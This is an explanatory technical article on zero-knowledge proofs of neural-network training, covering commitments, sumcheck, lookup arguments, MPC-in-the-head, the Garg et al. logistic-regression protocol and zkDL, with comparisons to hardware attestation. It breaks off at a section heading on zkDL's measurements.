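# Zero-knowledge proofs of neural network training compared with hardware attestation

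## What a proof of training states and how it is built

A zero-knowledge proof of training is a cryptographic proof that a particular set of weights (the numbers a model learns) resulted from running a stated training procedure on a particular dataset. A developer can use it to convince a customer, an auditor or a regulator of this while keeping both the weights and the data secret. Without such a proof, an outsider has to trust the developer or obtain the data and repeat the training, which takes roughly as much computation as the original run. In a competing approach, hardware attestation, the chip that ran the training signs a report of the code it loaded, and the outsider has to trust the chip's maker.

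Garg, Goel and colleagues formulated the notion in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023) with two kinds of dispute in mind. A lender that scores applicants with a model might be accused of neglecting measures meant to keep its decisions fair. A company accused of stealing a model might want to show that it trained its own. Handing over the model and the data would settle either dispute, but it would also reveal what the owner wants to keep confidential.

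### The claim

The developer is the prover, and the party who checks is the verifier. The prover claims to hold a model M that matches a commitment c_M, and a dataset D that matches a commitment c_D, such that the learning algorithm L, run on D, outputs M. A commitment is a short value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it, so that the prover cannot swap the data for something else afterwards. Training also consumes random numbers, for the initial weights and for the order of the examples. If s stands for these, the claim is:

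M = L(D, s), where c_M = Com(M; r_M) and c_D = Com(D, s; r_D)

Com is the public commitment function, and r_M and r_D are fresh random strings that keep the commitments from leaking their contents.

Cryptographers divide the values in such a claim into a public input, which both sides hold, and a witness, which only the prover holds. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual set-up, in which the prover writes the computation as an arithmetic circuit and proves that it knows a witness for which the circuit, given the public input, outputs zero. In a proof of training, the public input is the pair of commitments, the circuit contains L, and the witness contains M, D, s, the two random strings and every intermediate number the run computed.

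So L is public. The verifier in Garg and colleagues' definition receives the number of steps, the architecture, the learning rate and the batch size. It also sees the loss function, because the circuit has to compute its gradient. This is a drawback for commercial developers. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, observe that the training process is often a trade secret and that proofs of training do not hide it. They suggest that a regulator could check the proofs in private and issue certificates.

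To hide the loss from the verifier as well, the prover commits to a description of the training procedure, and the public circuit becomes an interpreter that reads this description as a hidden input. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, proposes a private specification of which the auditor sees only a hash. The verifier then knows that the run followed some fixed procedure without knowing which one. Showing that the procedure has a particular property, such as a loss with no undisclosed term, requires a further proof.

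The prover can keep almost everything else private. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the verifier receives a few digests, some budget figures and confirmation that the run obeyed a data policy. The examples, gradients, optimizer state and even the indices of the sampled examples remain hidden.

The claim also doesn't cover where D came from, so a developer who invents a dataset and trains on it faithfully can produce a valid proof. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) states the usual assumption that someone has authenticated the dataset, so the prover cannot craft or replace it. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) points out that a prover who picks the random seed can bias the model while executing every step correctly. The definition of Garg and colleagues allows the verifier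 to generate the randomness instead.

### Commitments, soundness and zero-knowledge

A commitment scheme must be hiding, meaning that the commitment reveals nothing about the contents, and binding, meaning that nobody can open it to different contents later. A cryptographic hash of the data is binding but does not guarantee hiding. If a weight can take only ten thousand values, a verifier can hash them all and look for the match. Mixing in a long random string, such as r_M or r_D, before hashing prevents this. Practical systems often use commitments with more algebraic structure. *zkDL* (2023), a proof system for neural-network training, uses Pedersen commitments, which are built from modular exponentiation or elliptic curves, to commit to the data, the labels and the initial weights together.

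A proof system is sound if a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false claim accepted. "Negligible" means that the probability falls faster than one over any polynomial as the security parameter, in effect the key length, grows. The standard textbook, *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023), distinguishes interactive proofs, which are sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, from arguments, where convincing "proofs" of false claims exist but take an impractical amount of computation to find. A post on the sumcheck protocol (ZKProof, 2020) reports strong evidence that interactive proofs cannot be short relative to a hidden witness. Short proofs of training are therefore arguments, although they are usually called proofs.

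*ZKBoost* (2026), which proves the training of decision-tree ensembles, requires that a successful prover "know" a suitable dataset and model, a property cryptographers call knowledge soundness. Proving only that a suitable dataset exists would establish little, because when a commitment is far shorter than the dataset, a great many datasets map to the same value, even though nobody can find two of them.

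A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. The formal test uses a simulator, a program that never sees the data or the model. If the simulator can produce transcripts that no efficient observer can tell from real ones, then the real ones contain nothing useful about the data or the model. A buyer should check for this property specifically, because people around cryptocurrencies often attach the label "ZK" to proofs that are succinct but not zero-knowledge, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*.

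A proof is succinct if its size and the time to check it grow more slowly than the computation. This is useful in practice because downstream users can check the proof without matching the prover's budget for GPUs, the chips that do most machine-learning arithmetic, as Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *zkLLMPoT*, a system that proves evaluation results of a committed language model. Succinctness does not reduce the prover's work. Garg and colleagues put the time to make a general-purpose succinct proof at a thousand times the training time or more, and most of the design work in this field goes into reducing that time.

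### One training step in whole numbers

A neural network learns by repeating one step many times. In the forward pass, the network computes predictions from a batch of examples, and a loss function measures how far they are from the targets. The backward pass computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and the update then shifts every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Most current optimizers also carry running averages from one step to the next, and the prover has to commit to these just as it does to the weights. *Training Witnesses* (2026), a design for recording training runs, has separate commitments for parameters, data and optimizer state.

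The smallest possible model, y = wx, has a single weight. If w = 1 and the only training example is x = 3 with a target of 5, the prediction is 3 and the error is 3 − 5 = −2. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is the error times x, which is −6. At a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−6) = 1.6.

A proof system cannot work with 0.1 or 1.6 directly. It does its arithmetic in a finite field, the integers modulo a prime number, where fractions in the everyday sense do not exist. The usual substitute is fixed-point arithmetic: multiply every real number by a scale, here 10, and keep the resulting integer. A product of two such integers carries the scale twice, so each multiplication needs a truncation, a division by 10 that discards the remainder. Modulo the prime 10,007 the same step looks like this:

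| Operation | Real numbers | Integers at scale 10 | Result modulo 10,007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, w × x | 1 × 3 = 3 | 10 × 30 = 300, truncated to 30 | 30 |
| Error | 3 − 5 = −2 | 30 − 50 = −20 | 9,987 |
| Gradient, error × x | −2 × 3 = −6 | −20 × 30 = −600, truncated to −60 | 9,947 |
| Rate × gradient | 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6 | 1 × (−60) = −60, truncated to −6 | 10,001 |
| New weight | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 | 10 + 6 = 16 | 16 |

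The last column shows how negative numbers are represented. By convention, a residue below half the prime stands for itself, and a residue above half the prime stands for itself minus the prime, so 9,987 means −20. Multiplication still works under this convention. For example, 9,987 × 30 = 299,610, which leaves a remainder of 9,407 when divided by 10,007, and 9,407 stands for −600, the correct product of −20 and 30.

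The encoding only works while the numbers stay small. With w = 9 and x = 9, each scaled by 10, the integer product is 8,100, which is above half the prime and so is read as −1,907. Even an honest computation would turn 81 into about −19. Garg and colleagues, who scale by 2^m instead of 10, therefore require a prime of at least 2^(M+m+κ). Here 2^M bounds every encoded number in training, and κ is a security margin.

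Truncation is the awkward operation because division in a finite field doesn't round to a nearby integer. Modulo 10,007, dividing 37 by 10 gives 9,010 rather than 3 or 4, because 10 × 9,010 equals 37. So the prover supplies the quotient q and the remainder r, and the circuit checks that the product equals 10q + r. For the first product, 300 = 10 × 30 + 0.

That equation alone does not stop the prover from cheating, because it has thousands of solutions modulo 10,007. The prover could offer q = 31 with r = 9,997, since 310 + 9,997 = 10,307, which leaves 300. Restricting r to the digits 0 to 9 rules this out but still allows q = 3,032 with r = 1, which would turn a prediction of 3 into 303.2. The correct answer becomes the only solution if the prover also shows that q lies between, say, −500 and 499. Every truncation therefore needs its own proof that q and r lie within their ranges. In a matrix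 product, the prover can add up a whole row of products before truncating, so it needs only one range proof for each output entry.

GPUs train in floating-point formats, in which rounding depends on the order of the additions. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore object that a fixed-point proof verifies a different computation from the one the GPU performed. A developer who uses such a proof has to commit to the weights that the fixed-point version of L produces, and these may differ somewhat from the weights of an ordinary run.

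### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

In a real network, w and x are matrices, and multiplying matrices takes up most of the arithmetic. Each fully connected layer needs one matrix product in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, one for the gradient of its weights and one to carry the error back to the previous layer. Accounting for every multiplication separately in the proof would take an impractical amount of computation, but checking a matrix product takes much less work than computing one.

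The simplest way to check a claim that matrix A times matrix B equals C goes back to the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds in the late 1970s. The verifier picks a random vector v, multiplies B by v, multiplies A by the result, and compares that with C times v. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). For v = (2, 3), B times v is (28, 38), A times that is (104, 236), and C times v is also (104, 236). If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, C times v would have been (104, 239), which doesn't match. The check misses this error only if the second entry of v is zero, which has a chance of one in 10,007 if the entry is chosen at random modulo 10,007.

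Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns by the schoolbook method takes about 69 billion multiplications. Checking the result takes three products of a matrix with a vector, or about 50 million multiplications. The ratio between the two counts grows in proportion to the number of rows.

But Freivalds' check requires the verifier to read all three matrices, which a proof of training must keep secret. Sumcheck, the protocol central to many current systems, treats each matrix as a polynomial, so the verifier needs only the polynomial's value at a single random point. If the rows and columns of a 2 by 2 matrix are numbered 0 and 1, the entries of A are the values of A(i, k) = 1 + 2i + k, those of B are the values of B(k, j) = 5 + 2k + j, and those of C are the values of C(i, j) = 19 + 24i + 3j + 4ij. These formulas, called multilinear extensions, also have values at points that correspond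 to no row or column, such as i = 2.

If C is correct, then for every i and j, C(i, j) = A(i, 0) × B(0, j) + A(i, 1) × B(1, j). Two different polynomials of such low degree can agree at only a small fraction of the points of a large field, so one random point is a good test. Say the verifier draws i = 2 and j = 3. Then C(2, 3) = 100, and the prover has to show that the two products on the right add up to 100. The prover sends the polynomial g(k) = A(2, k) × B(k, 3) = (5 + k)(8 + 2k) = 40 + 18k + 2k². The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100. To make sure that g is the right polynomial, the verifier draws another random value, k = 4, and computes g(4) = 144. The last step is to confirm that A(2, 4) × B(4, 3) = 9 × 16 = 144.

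Suppose the prover forges the corner entry again, so that C(2, 3) becomes 106. The true g, whose two values add up to 100, now fails the first comparison, so the prover must send a different quadratic. Two distinct quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the check at the random k catches the forgery except with a chance of 2 in 10,007. Including the chance that the forged C happens to agree with the true one at the random i and j, the total error stays under 4 in 10,007. That is far too high for serious use, which is one reason real systems use much larger fields. Garg and colleagues use a 128-bit field.

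For larger matrices, the protocol repeats the middle part. The inner index of a 4,096 by 4,096 product has twelve binary digits, so the protocol runs twelve rounds, each replacing one digit with a random number. The prover's extra work is mainly collapsing the rows of A and the columns of B with the random numbers. This takes on the order of n² operations, compared with the n³ the prover already used to compute the product.

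This leaves the values A(2, 4) and B(4, 3), which the verifier cannot compute because it does not have the matrices. The prover supplies them by opening commitments. Liang and colleagues commit to each table of weights or activations (the outputs of a layer) as a polynomial, using a scheme that lets the prover open the commitment at one chosen point and prove that the opening is correct. They also chain the layers, so that a claim about one layer's output reduces to a claim about its input, which is the previous layer's output, and so on back to the public data.

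Sumcheck alone hides nothing. The polynomial 40 + 18k + 2k² depends on A and B, and enough such polynomials would reveal both matrices. ZKProof explains that sumcheck must be combined with cryptographic commitments to be both succinct and zero-knowledge. In one such subroutine, from Garg and colleagues, the prover first commits to a random polynomial and states its sum. The verifier sends a random factor c, and they then run the protocol on c times the real polynomial plus the random one. The messages look random to the verifier, but a false sum for the real polynomial still makes the combined sum false for nearly every c. Finally, the Fiat–Shamir transformation, a standard technique, replaces the verifier's random choices with hashes of the messages so far, so the prover can publish one static proof that anyone can check.

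### ReLU, softmax and rounding

Sumcheck works well for sums and products, but a network also uses other operations. ReLU, a common activation function, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. But a finite field has no inherent notion of "positive". 9,987 represents −20 only by convention, and no low-degree polynomial matches ReLU on all residues. Rounding poses the same problem, as we saw with the truncations. Softmax, which turns a row of scores into probabilities, requires exponentials and a division.

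One solution is to split numbers into bits. To show that −20 is negative, the prover adds 512 and writes the result, 492, in binary as 0111101100. The circuit checks that each digit b satisfies b × b = b, which is true only of 0 and 1, and that the digits weighted by powers of two add up to 492. The leading digit is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for the rest, so multiplying the original number by this digit gives ReLU. Garg and colleagues also use the leading bit for comparisons but extract it differently. The drawback of splitting numbers into bits is that a ten-bit number needs ten extra values and about as many checks, for every activation in every step.

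A lookup argument often takes less work. The two parties agree on a public table, and the prover shows that all of its hidden values occur in it. For the remainders in the worked example, the table would be the digits 0 to 9. Many lookup arguments compare two sums of fractions. The prover commits to its values and to a count m_t of how often each table entry t occurs among them. The verifier then draws a random number α, and the prover shows that the sum of 1/(α − r) over all its values r equals the sum of m_t/(α − t) over the table. The three remainders in the example are all 0, so both sums equal 3/α. If the prover had used the remainder 9,997, the first sum would contain a term that no table entry can match, and the two sums would differ at nearly every α. For a function such as the exponential, each row of the table holds an input and its output, and another random number combines the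 two into one value.

Tables have to stay reasonably small. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues plan a table for activation functions on the 16-bit format BF16, which needs 2^16, or 65,536, rows, one for every possible input. With 32-bit inputs, the table would need more than four billion rows. For softmax and normalisation layers, Liang and colleagues use lookups for the exponentials and inverse square roots, and ordinary low-degree equations to connect the parts of the calculation. The verifier recomputes the tables itself instead of accepting them from the prover.

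### Why long runs need so much memory

An ordinary training program can overwrite the activations and gradients of each step once it has updated the weights. The prover cannot, because it needs every value twice. It must first commit to all the values before it learns the random points, since otherwise it could choose false values that pass at those points. It must then evaluate the committed polynomials at the random points, which involves every value again.

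One training step of the tiny model produces eleven numbers: three products, three quotients, three remainders, the error and the new weight. The program needed to keep only one of these, but a record of a thousand steps contains eleven thousand numbers. Garg and colleagues write that most existing succinct systems would require the prover to finish the training, keep every intermediate value and load the whole record into memory. They cite an earlier system, Ligero++, which ran out of memory on a 64-gigabyte machine when the dataset for linear regression exceeded 2,000 points.

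Proving time also grows with the length of training, and Tan and colleagues stress that the prover's work is proportional to the number of iterations in any method that proves each one. Memory use is easier to reduce, because the prover can read the record from disk in pieces, if the proof system permits it, or prove the steps one at a time and then prove that all the earlier proofs were valid, a technique called recursive composition.

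### The hardware alternative

Allen and colleagues describe a trusted execution environment, or TEE, as a dedicated module on the chip that isolates a computation from the rest of the machine, so that even the machine's operator can neither read nor alter it. When the environment starts, the hardware computes a hash of the code it loads, called the measurement. Attestation is the hardware's signed report of that measurement. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's keys and compares the measurement with the hash of the training program it expects. The training needs no finite field, tables or long record, and it runs at close to normal speed. In their comparison of techniques, Peng and colleagues rate the runtime overhead of TEEs as low and that of zero-knowledge proofs as moderate to high, while the security of a TEE depends on trust in the hardware vendor and the platform,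 and that of a proof depends on cryptographic assumptions. A valid signature shows that a genuine chip reported loading a certain program, but the verifier has to trust the manufacturer that the chip then executed the program faithfully.

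## Logistic regression: the first formal proof-of-training protocol

Garg and colleagues paired their definition of a proof of training with a working protocol for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in common use. The model has one weight for each feature of a record, such as a loan applicant's income or age. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability. Training starts from an arbitrary weight vector w and makes one update for each batch of B records:

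w ← w − (a/B) · Xᵀ(f(Xw) − y)

X is the batch, with one record per row, and y holds the true labels. The learning rate is a, and f is the activation function, which turns sums into probabilities. Each update requires multiplying by X, multiplying by its transpose Xᵀ, and evaluating f once per record.

### The security definition

The definition has three algorithms. Commit produces the commitment to the data and the random numbers, Prove outputs the model with its commitment and a proof, and Verify accepts or rejects. Verify must always accept an honest prover. Soundness requires that if the commitment to the data and random numbers was made honestly, no efficient adversary can get Verify to accept a model other than the one training produces from that data and those numbers, except with negligible probability. Zero-knowledge requires that a simulator can imitate the two commitments and the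 proof.

The definition also requires efficiency. If training takes time T, the proof's size must grow more slowly than T, and the prover's time can grow no faster than T log T. The verifier may take time proportional to T, so checking the proof need not be faster than training.

Beyond disputes over fairness and model theft, Garg and colleagues connect the work to the EU AI Act, which requires impact assessments and risk management. Another use is verifying differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its data. Developers usually achieve it by adding noise during training, and an outsider cannot confirm from the finished weights that they did.

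For such uses, evidence about the final model alone is not enough. Ligero++, the system that ran out of memory at 2,000 data points, proved only that a linear model had a low error. The earlier notion of "proof of learning" is meant to show that somebody spent the computation needed to obtain the weights. It does not aim to be zero-knowledge, and Garg and colleagues cite work showing that a prover can forge such evidence when it is used to prove correct training.

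### MPC-in-the-head

Garg and colleagues combined two existing approaches. General-purpose succinct systems could meet the security requirements, but they need too much time and memory. A technique called MPC-in-the-head has a much faster prover, but its proofs are at least as large as the computation.

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another. Ishai, Kushilevitz and colleagues (2007) turned such protocols into zero-knowledge proofs in *Zero-knowledge from secure multiparty computation*. The prover splits its secret among imaginary parties and simulates the protocol between them. It then commits separately to each party's view, which consists of that party's share of the secret, random numbers and messages. The verifier picks some parties at random, and the prover opens their views. The verifier checks that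 these parties followed the protocol and that each message sent between them matches the one received.

*MPC in the Head* (Heath, 2025) calculates the odds with three parties, of which the verifier opens two. If the claim is false, an honest simulation ends in rejection, so a cheating prover has to falsify the communication between at least one pair of parties. The verifier sees one of the three pairs, so it has at least a one-in-three chance of catching the forgery. After 69 repetitions with fresh randomness, the prover's chance of escaping every time is below one in a trillion. The secret stays safe because the protocol guarantees that two parties cannot work out the third's share.

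The size of the proof depends on how much the parties hold and send. Garg and colleagues chose a protocol in which a long sum of products takes very little communication. To share the number 5 among three parties, the prover draws a random line that has the value 5 at x = 0, such as 5 + 2x, and gives the parties its values at x = 1, 2 and 3. A single share reveals nothing, because a line through it could start anywhere. Suppose a record has the features 5 and 2, and the weights are 3 and 4:

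| Shared number | Polynomial | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 5 | 5 + 2x | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Weight 3 | 3 + 4x | 7 | 11 | 15 |
| Feature 2 | 2 + x | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Weight 4 | 4 + 3x | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 5 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 23 | 23 + 36x + 11x² | 70 | 139 | 230 |

Each party fills in the last row by itself. Party 1, for example, computes 7 × 7 + 3 × 7 = 70. Three points determine a quadratic, so the parties can recover the result from one number each: 3 × 70 − 3 × 139 + 230 = 23. They would still send one number each if the record had 1,024 features. In the real protocol, they first add shares of a random number so that nobody sees the 23. The protocol also packs 64 numbers into each polynomial instead of one, a technique called packed secret sharing.

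### Truncation with a random mask

Truncations still need range proofs, but Garg and colleagues move these to a stage before the prover has any data.

Suppose the parties hold shares of 237 and want to divide it by 10. They also hold shares of a random mask, 416, and of its last digit, 6. They add the mask to 237 and reveal the total, 653, which hides the 237 if the mask comes from a much larger range. They then add the shared 6 to their hidden number and subtract 3, the last digit of the revealed total. This gives 240, which divides by 10 exactly to give 24. With a mask ending in 0, 1 or 2, the result would have been 23, so the method rounds 23.7 up with a probability of 0.7.

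This works only if the masks lie in the right range, so the prover splits them into bits and gives a succinct proof that they do. The masks also decide which way each number rounds, so they count as part of the training randomness, and the prover has to commit to them from the start.

The usual S-shaped activation function would require exponentials, so Garg and colleagues replace it with three straight pieces: 0 below −1/2, x + 1/2 between −1/2 and 1/2, and 1 above 1/2. Choosing the right piece requires comparisons, which can be done by using the same masking trick to extract the leading bit of a number. Earlier work found that such substitutes reduce accuracy only slightly, but the proof then applies to this modified training algorithm.

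### How the hybrid proof works

The implementation simulates 512 parties, of which the verifier opens 64. Garg and colleagues bound the chance that a cheating prover escapes detection at 2^(−n/8) for n parties, or 2^−64 here, so the proof does not need to be repeated. This bound is ample when a live verifier picks the parties, but it leaves less margin if a hash picks them, because a prover can then retry in private.

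The data is the obstacle to a short proof. Each party holds 1/64 of the dataset's size in shares, twice over, because the two matrix products need the data packed by rows and by columns. For a 4 GB dataset, 64 complete views would contain about 8 GB. The protocol therefore keeps the data shares out of the opened views:

1. The prover commits to the data shares of every party and gives succinct proofs that the shares are valid, that the row and column versions contain the same data, and that later passes only reorder it.
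2. It does the same for the masks and other random numbers, including the range proofs.
3. It simulates the training and commits to the parties' views, without the data shares.
4. The verifier picks 64 parties, and the prover opens their views. The verifier checks the truncations and activation functions directly, by redoing each party's small calculations.
5. For the sums of products that involve data shares, the prover gives one sumcheck proof per party and matrix product, which covers all the batches at once.
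6. The prover shows that the parties' final shares match the committed model.

The protocol uses succinct proofs to compress the matrix products, which are large but regular, and MPC-in-the-head to handle the truncations and comparisons, which take a lot of computation to prove succinctly. The proof grows slowly with the number of features. With batches of 1,024 records, increasing the number of features from 128 to 1,024 raises the size of the opened views from 623 to 765 KB per batch.

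This design also lets the prover stream data from disk, because it needs only the current weights and the shares of one batch to simulate an update. The succinct proofs would normally put all values of one kind into a single huge polynomial, but the prover can split them across smaller polynomials that fit in memory, which makes the proof somewhat longer. Garg and colleagues expect ordinary laptops to handle datasets of tens of gigabytes this way, but they had not built this version, and their prototype ran on a machine with 512 GB of memory.

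### The experiment

The test dataset had 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, about 4 GB at 16 bytes per number. The prover used a single processor thread and proved one pass over the data in 256 batches.

| Phase | Prover time | Verifier time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline (masks and random numbers) | not measured | not measured | under 140 MB, estimated |
| Data checks | 3,690 s | 2.5 s | about 5 MB |
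| Online (the training itself) | 518 s | under 30 s | about 200 MB |

The proof is roughly 350 MB, less than a tenth the size of the dataset. Ordinary training took about 1 second in 64-bit floating point and about 11.5 seconds in the 128-bit field, even though the field timing excludes the activation function and the fixed-point truncations.

The data checks and the online phase together took 4,208 seconds, about 4,200 times as long as ordinary training and 366 times as long as training with arithmetic in a large field. The online phase alone took 518 and 45 times as long, respectively. The comparison with ordinary training is the relevant one for a developer deciding whether to produce a proof, since ordinary training is the alternative. The comparison with large-field training isolates the time the protocol adds. The data checks, which Garg and colleagues timed with batches of 256 instead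 of 1,024, account for almost 90 percent of the total time.

Both ratios leave out the offline phase, which contains the range proofs for every mask. Garg and colleagues did not implement this phase and describe its prover time as long. A prover can run it while its machines are idle, but it still adds computation, so the full overhead is higher than 4,200 by an unknown amount.

The protocol's overhead is no lower than the thousandfold minimum that Garg and colleagues give for general systems. Its clearer advance is in scale, although the comparison with Ligero++ and its 2,000 points overstates this advance because the new protocol had eight times the memory. Checking the proof also took longer than the training. A verifier with access to the data could have repeated the run in a second, so the proof here provides secrecy but doesn't save time.

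### Proving the result instead of the steps

Real training often makes many passes over the data. Tan and colleagues estimate that the protocol would need about 145 hours for 1,000 passes over a dataset with the same number of records and 128 features. With 1,024 features, 1,000 passes at the measured 4,208 seconds each would take 49 days, compared with 17 minutes for ordinary training.

They also measured how much a prover gains by choosing the random seed. On each of five datasets, they trained 1,000 logistic regression models that differed only in the seed. Among test records that the reference model classified with some confidence, choosing the seed could flip the classification of 13.5 percent on the worst dataset and 1.5 percent on the best. A lender could keep retraining with new seeds until the model rejects a particular applicant, then produce a valid proof of that training run.

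Their alternative ignores the steps and proves that the final weights w lie close to the best possible weights w*. It requires a convex loss, which has no valleys apart from the lowest one, plus a standard penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² on large weights. The penalty makes the loss curve upwards at least at the rate λ in every direction, so a small gradient means that the minimum is near:

‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / λ

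The prover has to compute only one gradient over the data, however long the training took. For 246,013 records with 121 features, this took 4.9 hours, about 30 times less than the 145 hours for the step-by-step protocol. But Tan and colleagues used 16 threads and a different proof system. The advantage also depends on the number of passes, since the step-by-step protocol, at about 522 seconds per pass, would be faster for runs of up to 33 passes. Proving that a model is close to the optimum also doesn't show how the developer trained it, so it cannot replace a step-by-step proof where a rule prescribes the training procedure.

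### From one layer to many

Developers also use logistic regression when they freeze a large pretrained network and train a new last layer on its outputs to tell two classes apart, a use Garg and colleagues discuss. The network's outputs, called features, take the place of the dataset, so the verifier needs assurance that they came from that network. The network's provider could sign the features, and the prover would then show in zero-knowledge that it knows valid signatures. This adds little to the work of proving the training.

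Garg and colleagues see no fundamental barrier to extending the protocol to deep networks, which also consist of matrix products and activation functions. But the proof is small largely because logistic regression evaluates only one activation function per record. In the benchmarks, each additional record in a batch adds about 0.6 KB to the opened views. If every unit of a hidden layer added as much, a layer of 4,096 units would add about 2.4 MB per record on every pass, while a record with 1,024 features occupies only 16 KB. Training such networks also takes far longer than a second even without a proof. Garg and colleagues left the necessary optimisations to later work. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) presents Kaizen, a system designed for deep networks.

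## Networks of ten million parameters: zkDL, Kaizen and SUMMER

Three proof systems cover a whole training step, from the forward pass to the update, for deep networks of 10 to 12 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights). zkDL takes less than a second to prove each step, Kaizen 15 minutes and SUMMER 70 seconds. These times are not directly comparable, because a zkDL proof covers a block of steps, so a long run needs many proofs, while Kaizen and SUMMER finish with one short proof of the entire run.

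### Sumcheck layer by layer

All three systems use sumcheck rather than MPC-in-the-head. In the earlier example, sumcheck reduced a claim about a matrix product to two values, A(2, 4) = 9 and B(4, 3) = 16, which the prover confirmed by opening commitments. Making commitments takes a lot of computation, and ChainSafe's *Understanding GKR*, an explanatory post from a blockchain company, calls such cryptographic work a frequent bottleneck in succinct proofs. The GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, avoids most of this work. If A is the result of an earlier calculation, the prover runs sumcheck again on that calculation instead of committing to A.

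Suppose A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), is the product of P, with rows (1, 0) and (3, 1), and Q, with rows (1, 2) and (0, −2). The multilinear extensions are P(i, k) = 1 + 2i − k − ik and Q(k, j) = 1 + j − k − 3kj. The claim A(2, 4) = 9 then means that

P(2, 0) × Q(0, 4) + P(2, 1) × Q(1, 4) = 5 × 5 + 2 × (−8) = 9

After one round with the random value k = 3, the prover only has to justify P(2, 3) = −4 and Q(3, 4) = −34. If P and Q are intermediate results, the procedure continues until it reaches the inputs of the whole computation, and only these need commitments. Avoiding commitments to intermediate results is one reason Thaler (2025), in *Sum-check Is All You Need*, treats sumcheck as a foundation for fast provers.

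In a neural network, the chain breaks at activation functions such as ReLU, which low-degree polynomials cannot express. The prover therefore has to commit to extra values there and prove they are correct. A training step goes through each ReLU twice, once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass.

### zkDL: one set of bits for both passes

In the backward pass, a ReLU unit lets the gradient through if its input in the forward pass was positive and blocks it otherwise. Both passes therefore depend on the sign of the input, and *zkDL* uses this shared dependence in a sub-protocol called zkReLU. The auxiliary inputs, which the prover commits to, are the binary digits of the unit's input and of the gradient that arrives from the layer above.

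The digits also take care of truncation. The input to a unit comes out of a matrix product, so with a scale of 8, for example, the unit has to divide it by 8. The table follows two units in eight-bit arithmetic, where the leading digit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32 and so on down to 1:

| | Positive input | Negative input |
|---|---|---|
| Input from the matrix product | 83 | −83 |
| Its digits | 01010011 | 10101101 |
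| Leading digit | 0 | 1 |
| Input divided by 8 and rounded | 10 | −10 |
| Output of the unit | (1 − 0) × 10 = 10 | (1 − 1) × (−10) = 0 |
| Gradient from the layer above | −45 | −45 |
| Gradient divided by 8 and rounded | −6 | −6 |
| Gradient passed down | (1 − 0) × (−6) = −6 | (1 − 1) × (−6) = 0 |

The rounded input is the number formed by the first five digits, plus the sixth digit, which decides whether to round up. For −83, this gives −11 + 1 = −10. Besides the usual checks on the digits, the prover has to show that the output row and the last row follow from them. Sumcheck can prove all of this because it involves only sums and products. Earlier work on verifiable training changed the network by replacing ReLU with squares or other polynomials, whereas zkReLU proves ReLU itself, apart from the rounding.

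The digits take up a lot of space. The implementation uses a scale of 2^16 and 32-bit numbers, which grow to 48 bits when the scale is applied twice. Each unit needs two 48-bit numbers, or 96 binary digits, for every example in the batch. With eight hidden layers of 1,024 units and a batch of 64, that is about 50 million digits per training step, roughly five for every weight in the network.

### Proving the steps out of order

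A GKR proof normally runs backwards through the computation, layer by layer, because each sumcheck starts from the value that the previous one left open. zkDL can check each layer on its own, because the prover has committed to digits on both sides of every layer and to all weights and their gradients, which fixes the inputs and outputs of each layer's calculation. Layers in different training steps can also be checked independently. The second part of the system, FAC4DNN (flat arithmetic circuit for deep neural networks), uses this independence to prove many calculations of the same kind at once.

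For example, suppose the two products are 2 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 5 = 20. The prover numbers them n = 0 and n = 1 and treats n as one more index. The left factors become X(n) = 2 + 2n, the right factors Y(n) = 3 + 2n and the results Z(n) = 6 + 14n. The verifier draws a random number, say 3, and asks for Z(3), which is 48. This is a weighted sum of the two results, −2 × 6 + 3 × 20. One sumcheck round over n proves that the same weighted sum of the two products is also 48. The weights −2 and 3 are the values of −2 + 5n at n = 0 and n = 1. If the verifier draws n = 2 in this round, the weight becomes 8 and the prover's polynomial has the value 336. The verifier divides by 8 and is left with a single claim, X(2) × Y(2) = 42, which holds because 6 × 7 = 42.

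This reduces the two products to one. With matrices in place of single numbers, the remaining claim is about one matrix product, which ordinary sumcheck can prove. Each doubling of the number of products adds only one round. The network in the experiment has seven 1,024 by 1,024 weight matrices, so 1,024 training steps contain 7,168 forward products of this size, and stacking them all takes 13 extra rounds.

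This is safe only because the prior commitments stop the prover from adjusting one layer's output after seeing the random values used for the next. The verifier also needs to know that the pieces are consistent, for example that the backward product uses the same weights as the forward product. A further sumcheck, which *zkDL* calls re-indexing, compares the stacks using a public list of which entry belongs where.

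Aggregation takes more memory because the prover has to keep the records of all the steps in a stack. Stacking a whole run would require keeping every checkpoint, so zkDL divides the run into blocks and proves each one separately.

### What zkDL measured

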